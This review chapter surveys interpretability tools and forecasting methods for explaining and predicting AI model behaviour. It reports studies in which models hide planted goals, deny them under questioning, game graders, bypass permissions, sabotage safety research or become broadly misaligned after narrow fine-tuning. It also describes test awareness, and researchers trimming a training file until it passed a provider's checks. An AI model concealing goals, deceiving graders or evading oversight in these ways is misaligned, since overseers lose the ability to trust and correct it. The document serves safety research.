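Some attention heads look back to the previous line break to count from it. The researchers found that in lists of changes to computer code, these heads sometimes look back instead to "@@", a marker programmers use there and a sensible place to start counting. The researchers then put "@@" into the sentence about aluminium, without changing the length of the line. The marker means nothing in ordinary prose, but the heads attended partly to it, and the model no longer correctly predicted a line break, which it had given a probability of 79% before the change.

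Almost any odd insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers also tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely continuation. A few disrupted the prediction severely, and most of those looked like code or punctuation that separates sections. Pairs that distracted the counting heads more also tended to disrupt the prediction more, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

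This is better evidence of foresight than the CLIP case. People might guess that a label could mislead a system that reads, but they would be much less likely to guess that "@@" makes a chatbot lose count. The researchers had to know which heads do the counting and examine them in a different kind of text. But the mistake is harmless, and the prediction concerns one small skill that the model performs very reliably. Even for that skill, Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, so nobody could use their account to predict where it will break a line in a document whose width keeps changing.

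## Whether interpretability tools help explain unexpected behaviour

The researchers who made Claude 3.5 Haiku lose count had already worked out how it counts. Investigators usually know less when a model does something odd and they have to find out why. They often use an activation-reading tool, which turns activations into features or sentences without changing the model. The tool's value is its uplift, which is how much better investigators do with it than without it. Researchers mostly measure uplift with auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and test whether investigators can find it without being told what it is.

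### Finding a planted behaviour

In the best-known auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing its reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to cater to 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

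*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators discovered the model's hidden aim. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but their success also depended on access to the model's training data, which makes the result weaker evidence for those tools than it first seemed. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents attempt the same task, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The tool may have helped mainly by finding documents that revealed the aim.

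Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the game with a newer tool, the natural-language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in a few paragraphs, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. Agents with this tool could discover the hidden aim without any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

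This success depended on choosing the right layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual quirks but not of the aim behind them. The researchers chose the layer where earlier work on this model had found a relevant feature, an advantage that someone investigating a new model wouldn't have.

AuditBench contains 56 models, because one is too few to judge a tool by. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by training four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger form of training.

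The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
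| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training.

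Some effects were much larger than the averages. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific legislation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs by starting the model's answers for it, with a helper.

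A tool can also provide the right clue without helping the agent that uses it. When an agent investigated a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents become more capable.

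### Traces of the planting

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on ordinary web text before and after training them on a narrow subject, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When a model had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", although the text was unrelated to baking.

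An agent given these differences identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The training probably left this trace because every example shared a theme, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, and the broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or none.

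This is hard to correct for, because the method used to plant a quirk affects how easily tools find it, in ways nobody can yet predict. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, producing 61 small models. The quirks were false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. Because the researchers adjusted the training to make different versions of a quirk appear about equally often, differences in how easily a tool found them can't simply reflect how strong they were.

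Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 10.8% for models whose quirk the researchers had incorporated into a stage of ordinary chatbot training, and 16.3% for models that had acquired a quirk by imitating another model's answers. Mixing in unrelated text, which had worked for Minder and colleagues, had no consistent effect here. It substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The easiest planting method to detect also varied by quirk, so a tool's score on one planted behaviour is a poor guide to its score on another, let alone on a behaviour that nobody planted.

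### Behaviours nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested activation-reading tools on behaviours that had arisen without anyone planting them. Their method, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Sample: run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen: have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and pick out unexpected behaviours.
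3. Investigate: have an agent edit the prompt, run the model another 30 times and measure how often the behaviour now occurs. The agent does 5 to 15 of these experiments for each behaviour.
4. Verify: have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than its first input, then adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind of mistake. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

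Gemma made the mistake about 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower". Showing it the function without the rest of the script hardly changed the rate, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. A comment explaining what the inputs did lowered the rate only to 73%. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into test questions, each based on a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They dropped the claims in between because chance could easily put them in the wrong group. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigating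 agent thought each edit was worth trying.

A predictor then read the original conversation and one claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times. This tests counterfactual simulatability, described earlier, with the tool's output as the explanation. The table gives the scores for claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

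| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second target model, and for predictors that could consult the tools ten times. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found none that helped.

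### Why the tools added nothing

Karvonen and colleagues think planted and natural behaviours leave different evidence. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The predictor has already read the prompt, but needs to know which of the many things in it caused the behaviour.

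The tools' outputs almost never included this information. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal connection for three of the 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, or 0.6%. Reading the description of every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed.

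Some outputs did help. For the randomNum mistake, the autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which supported the right answer. Other outputs were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel the user hadn't mentioned, "xqc", because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. It had answered correctly when it saw only the conversation.

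The natural-language autoencoder generally made Opus 4.8 more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter. Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't matter, but fell from 73% to 63% on those that did.

### Guessing the cause without a tool

People often defend these tools as a way to generate hypotheses rather than to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence in an appendix, using four discoveries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published as examples of what natural-language autoencoders can do.

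In the first example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in their original languages. In the second example, the model ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported 491, which it had already worked out itself. The researchers also found that the model planned a rhyme before writing the line, and that it kept stating a wrong answer because it had memorised it in training.

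Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without revealing its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess or among the first three.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in Russian | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
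| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

So a model could usually have proposed the cause from the behaviour alone. The test may slightly overstate how often, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. Researchers had also reported that an earlier Claude model plans its rhymes, and Opus 4.5 may have learned this from its training data.

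The team investigating the Russian answer still had to decide which of the five guesses to pursue, and the autoencoder seems to have pointed them to the right one. If so, it helped them choose between hypotheses, which it failed to do in the main experiment. Karvonen and colleagues accept that such tools can suggest hypotheses in other kinds of work, such as scanning large numbers of conversations for unusual readings.

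### What the test left out

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not intervene, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activations could in effect run the experiment instead of predicting its result. This rule excludes the swaps and ablations that provided the best evidence about mechanisms in smaller networks.

The CHIVE result also doesn't cover one use of natural-language autoencoders, in which researchers edit a description, convert it back into an activation and see what the model does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, along with the related words, the model dropped its rabbit ending about half the time. The CHIVE result is therefore evidence only against reading activations. The missing causal information may be in the weights or circuits, or in the activations in a form that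 current tools don't capture.

The behaviours may also have been too simple to test the tools well. A model may represent a deliberate trick, such as writing code to fool a grader, more distinctly than a simple slip in explaining some code. The selection of cases seems a more definite problem. CHIVE can explain a behaviour only if an agent can change it by editing the prompt, so a careful reader can usually find the cause in the text. A tool might do better where the conversation contains no such clue.

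Interpretability tools may matter most where no experiment can check their findings, such as when investigators want to know whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test awareness in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In ten, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested awareness in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Only two of 50 real coding sessions showed such signs, and both were about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs and never increased them.

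This is good evidence that the readings track something real. But the prompts also varied in how much they looked like tests, so someone who read only the conversations might have ranked them similarly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tests with checkable answers, like theirs, are the best available proxy for cases we can't check. We have less reason to trust a tool in those cases if it adds nothing on the tests.

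### Causal claims in system cards

Anthropic frequently uses these tools in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In one case from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The natural-language autoencoder described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind. Anyone reading the script might have suspected the same, so it is unclear how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards have this problem, because they don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the conversation.

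System cards often include claims about what a model believed, for instance that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief. It therefore implies a prediction about what the model would have done in other circumstances, and the tools failed to improve predictions of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They acknowledge that designing a change that isolates the suspected cause is often hard.

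The timing of a representation also matters, because a representation of deception that appears after an act doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. In the calculator case, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer and not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it. They then used a separate method, which traces how features affect an output, to confirm that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation. Checking a reading with a second method is a better approach to incident investigations, which Anthropic's interpretability team now treats as a priority, than using a reading alone.

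Natural-language autoencoders also produce false statements. Their training rewards text from which the activation can be rebuilt, whether or not the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false statements about the conversations, though usually on the right theme. They trust a statement more if it recurs over several tokens. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small Qwen model in which the autoencoder started from deliberately implausible statements. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate rebuilding is therefore no evidence that the descriptions are true.

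### Models that predict themselves

Researchers can train a model to predict its own behaviour instead of reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues did this with the CHIVE claims. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change what it had done, and trained it to give the answer they had measured. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

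They then tested the models on questions of a kind not in the training data. A user asks for a judgement on a moral dispute and adds their own opinion, or asks an exam question and adds a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model has to say whether it would have answered differently without the opinion or hint. The right answer is yes in half the cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

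| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

The training helped in every case, though a stronger model that only read the conversation usually did better. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific claims that were often wrong.

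A model might predict its own behaviour because it has privileged access to its internal state, or because it has learned from many examples how it tends to behave. To separate these possibilities, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so there was no sign of privileged access. Belinda Li and colleagues had found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves on questions about hints, and it isn't clear why the results differ.

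A more recent study, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), appears to show a large advantage. It gives a Qwen model a second role, the "observer", which uses the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it, such as whether the assistant lied, flattered the user or cheated on a coding task. The observer scored 0.907 on average, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

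However, an outside model without this training scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations. The training may have suited the outside models badly, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of shared weights. The study leaves open whether the observer reports on internal states or has only learned to model the assistant's behaviour.

Training the observer also made the assistant easier to check. When the researchers put the same questions directly to the retrained assistant, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. They don't know whether the assistant had become better at reporting on itself or had changed its behaviour in ways that were easier to detect. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

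## Foreseeing the unexpected effects of training

Auditing games and activation-reading tools start with a model that already behaves oddly. Developers would rather know what training will do before they run it. The best-studied test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on flawed data from a narrow domain starts to behave harmfully in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and published the finding in February 2025. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, so we can ask whether any of them would have let people predict it, or whether they only make it seem predictable in hindsight.

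### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model a small amount of extra training) on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended. In conversations unrelated to code, its output also included malicious advice, deception and claims that AI should enslave humans, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a roundup of reactions to the result.

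The model gave troubling answers to about 20% of non-coding questions, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. The rate was about 50% for a question about ruling the world and about 5% for a request for three thoughts about humans and AIs. Betley and colleagues also varied the training data.

| Training data | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
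| Insecure code, 6,000 examples | Yes |
| Insecure code, 2,000 examples | Very weak |
| Secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, which the user requests for a security class | None |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Only when the trigger appears |
| Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Some |
| Numbers from a model with no special instructions | None |

The security-class version contained the same code, so the code alone can't be the cause. The two versions differ in what the code implies about whoever would write it.

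In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explains that the team found the effect by accident while studying whether a model that writes insecure code can report that it does. OpenAI's checks rejected the training file, so Betley removed suspicious-looking examples until it passed. Betley then happened to ask the trained model how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, one answer was clearly misaligned. Someone who asked the final version of that question ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answers.

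### Who expected it

Before releasing the paper, the team showed researchers a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are much better evidence than ratings collected afterwards, because the respondents didn't know which results were real. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so we can't convert it into surprisal.

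After publication, many people wrote that they had expected the result. Most of these claims cannot be checked, and a real earlier prediction may be much vaguer than the result. Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, and was still surprised. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that training on insecure code will change a model's behaviour outside code, and a 2% chance that the change, if it happens, will be general malice. If the model then becomes generally malicious, the vague prediction has come true with a surprisal of 1 bit, but general malice had a probability of 1% (50% × 2%), so its surprisal is 6.64 bits.

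The referees for the version that appeared in *Nature* also disagreed, as its *Peer Review File* shows. One called the generalisation from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising". Another called it "an unexpected generalisation effect" in the first round, but argued in the second that earlier work had made it unsurprising. Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, and the referee concluded that a narrow dataset could naturally weaken refusal everywhere.

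Betley and colleagues replied that a model that no longer refuses harmful requests is different from one that responds harmfully to harmless requests. Their experiments support this, since models they trained to comply with harmful requests behaved quite differently from the insecure-code models. The survey respondents could also have known about the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had described months earlier, but they didn't expect the result. Foster and Keane found that thinking of an explanation makes an outcome feel less surprising, so the referee's second reaction is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the result.

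The same referee thought the effect was small. On 48 further questions the team had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. Betley and colleagues pointed to later results, including a rate of 48% for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, and rates close to 40% for an open Qwen model after training on risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model and the data, and someone who knew only the original headline result would have made poor forecasts for many open models.

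### A change of character

In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans gave the leading explanation, which is that a chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and the extra training changes how the model represents that character. The model's training data describes many generally malicious people, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when they write Python.

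To put this argument in terms of probability, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the characters a model could play is malicious in general, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious only when writing code. Both kinds would write the insecure answers, so after the model is trained on those answers, the generally malicious kind is still 100 times more probable than the other. If users ask for insecure code for a class, an ordinary helpful character would write it too, so training on those answers doesn't make malicious characters more probable. Evans stresses that this is not a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

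Researchers have found evidence for the idea inside models. Betley and colleagues describe in the *Peer Review File* how Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find features they could strengthen to make a model misaligned or weaken to realign it. The strongest included one for a "toxic persona" and others for sarcastic advice and satire. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations, and that removing it reduced the misalignment.

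All of this came after the discovery, but the persona explanation has since had one clear success with a new case. Evans's team, thinking in terms of characters, asked whether entirely harmless data could cause misalignment. They trained a model on 90 innocuous facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a favourite composer, which together fit Adolf Hitler. The model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data contained no politics. The method also worked with US presidents.

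A persona explanation would not have let a developer predict whether training a model to cheat on coding tasks would make it broadly misaligned. According to Betley and colleagues' summary, Wang's team found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive but not broadly misaligned. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks did become broadly misaligned, and even tried to sabotage safety research. A persona explanation fits both results if one assumes that the cheating suggested a different character in each case.

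In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as we might expect, but so did the most upvoted answers, to a lesser degree. It isn't obvious what bad character the most upvoted answers would suggest.

Evans's team also trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with seafood included something poisonous. The model generally behaved well, but when a user asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The persona explanation is compatible with this, because a villain who poisoned every dish would not fit the normal recipes. But a developer couldn't use it to predict whether the trigger would be fish, recipes or the sea.

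### Distance from the training data

We can also ask which prompts will bring out a model's misalignment, rather than what character it has learned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from the model as it was before the extra training. They averaged the original model's activations at one layer over the training prompts. They then ran it on 822 other prompts, mostly ordinary requests that a malicious model could answer harmfully, and measured how far each prompt's activations pointed away from that average. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

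After the training, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. It was only −0.07 in the original models, so the tendency of some prompts to get harmful answers from any model can't fully explain the result.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual prompts are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores within groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the figure for the layer that worked best, although the pattern held at many others. For the three bad-advice datasets, open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, so a forecaster might have done fairly well just by judging how open-ended a prompt was. This would not have worked for the fourth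 dataset, insecure code.

Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict the fine-tuned model's scores on individual prompts, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. However, they first had to fit their formula to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts, which a developer can't do before training.

The distance results suggest that the form of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues compared the same content as advice and as code, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Their results also limit the claim about a shared direction. In the Olmo model, the misalignment directions for medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate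 of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%, so removing a direction found in one model does not reliably correct another.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent relation between distance and harm, and the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. That conclusion is a little too strong. The comparison shows that fine-tuning differs from an instruction to be evil, but a model could also learn a character that appears mainly in conversations like its training data, as happened with seafood.

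Distance predicted almost none of the variation in harm scores between versions of a question that differed only in random tokens added to the end. These tokens hardly changed the question's meaning, but the scores varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average. Distance did little better when the researchers reworded the questions. A direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but it too is available only after training.

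### Training on one value and changing another

Training for good traits can also have side effects. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four models, each copy on one value, and measured how the training changed the copy's adherence to the other values. In each test scenario, the model had to choose between actions supported by two different values.

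The score is the change in the rate as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. Suppose a model's responses favor honesty in 60% of conflicts. If training the model to be considerate raises this to 80%, the score is +0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. If the rate falls to 45%, the score is −0.25, because it fell by 15 of a possible 60 points.

To predict these scores, the researchers generated answers that supported or opposed each value and took the average difference between the activations for the two sets. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if the two values produced similar differences. Predictions from the best activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on written descriptions of the values. No method based on similarity could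 exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

Some of this improvement comes from using examples instead of definitions. Comparing only the text of the example answers worked much better than comparing descriptions, though not as well as comparing activations. Liu and colleagues also expected models trained on sets of similar values to hold to those values better under pressure. In 64 models that had each learned six values, similarity measured from activations correlated with how well the models held to their values (a correlation of 0.43), while similarity between the written descriptions had no clear relation to it.

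### Five thousand forecasts

Developers usually want to know whether a particular dataset is safe to train on. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this into more than 5,000 questions about whether training one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets would clearly increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and resisting shutdown.

The answers came from multiple-choice tests. For each kind of misbehaviour, a model answered each of 200 questions 20 times, and every question had one misaligned option. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training data caused in the same model. The final test paired the five strongest models with datasets absent from the forecasters' own training. The answer was yes for 22% of its 426 questions.

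Frontier models that read part of the dataset and gave a probability did poorly. Their AUROC, the ranking score also used in the bracket experiment, ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.45.

Chen and colleagues did better by combining four signals:

- **Base rate:** how often this misbehaviour increased in other training runs.
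- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes towards this misbehaviour, according to AI models that inspect the data.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model picks the misaligned option before training.

A simple statistical formula, fitted to the results for weaker models, turns the signals into a probability. It achieved an AUROC of 0.80. None of the signals uses activations or weights, so the method works for models whose internals are secret. The only signal that depends on the model about to be trained is the prior tendency, which comes from the model's answers.

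| Information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models read 100 training examples | 0.57–0.64 |
| They also see how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Base rate alone | 0.71 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.74 |
| All four signals | 0.80 |

The base rate does well overall because some kinds of misbehaviour increase much more often than others. But it is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between them. When Chen and colleagues compared cases with the same misbehaviour, the base rate scored exactly 0.50, the base rate combined with prior tendency scored 0.70, and all four signals together scored 0.79. Reading the data therefore helps most with choosing between datasets, which is the choice developers face.

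Results from weaker models are also useful, and the first such model provides most of the benefit. The four-signal forecaster's base rate comes from these results, and without that base rate its AUROC falls to 0.66. The forecaster has little ability to predict how models will differ in their responses, and Chen and colleagues call it mostly a "dataset-level hazard estimator".

Its forecasts for individual cases are also far from certain. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), was 0.134. Forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.173, so the four signals reduce the error by a little under a quarter.

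Chen and colleagues did not test activations, so their results can't show how much activations would add. The studies of distance and values suggest that activations contain information descriptions miss, but those studies are about which prompts or values a given kind of training will affect. A developer choosing a dataset can already learn a good deal by having an AI read it and training a small model on it first.

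It is unclear how far any of this applies to ordinary use, because a model that picks a bad option in a test may not act that way in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from a dataset of ordinary conversations. Training on the filtered data caused less misalignment on the multiple-choice tests in all four models they tried, but the reductions were mostly very small. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random reduced misalignment more. In simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, GPT-4.1's average score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 points on a ten-point scale after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

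The forecaster's designers also had the benefit of hindsight. They included the breadth signal because they already knew that narrow flaws can cause broad misalignment, and they chose the 16 kinds of misbehaviour in advance. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by asking a question unrelated to the purpose of their experiment. Chen and colleagues propose a harder test, in which a forecaster would have to flag dangerous datasets even when they cause a kind of misbehaviour left out of its own training.
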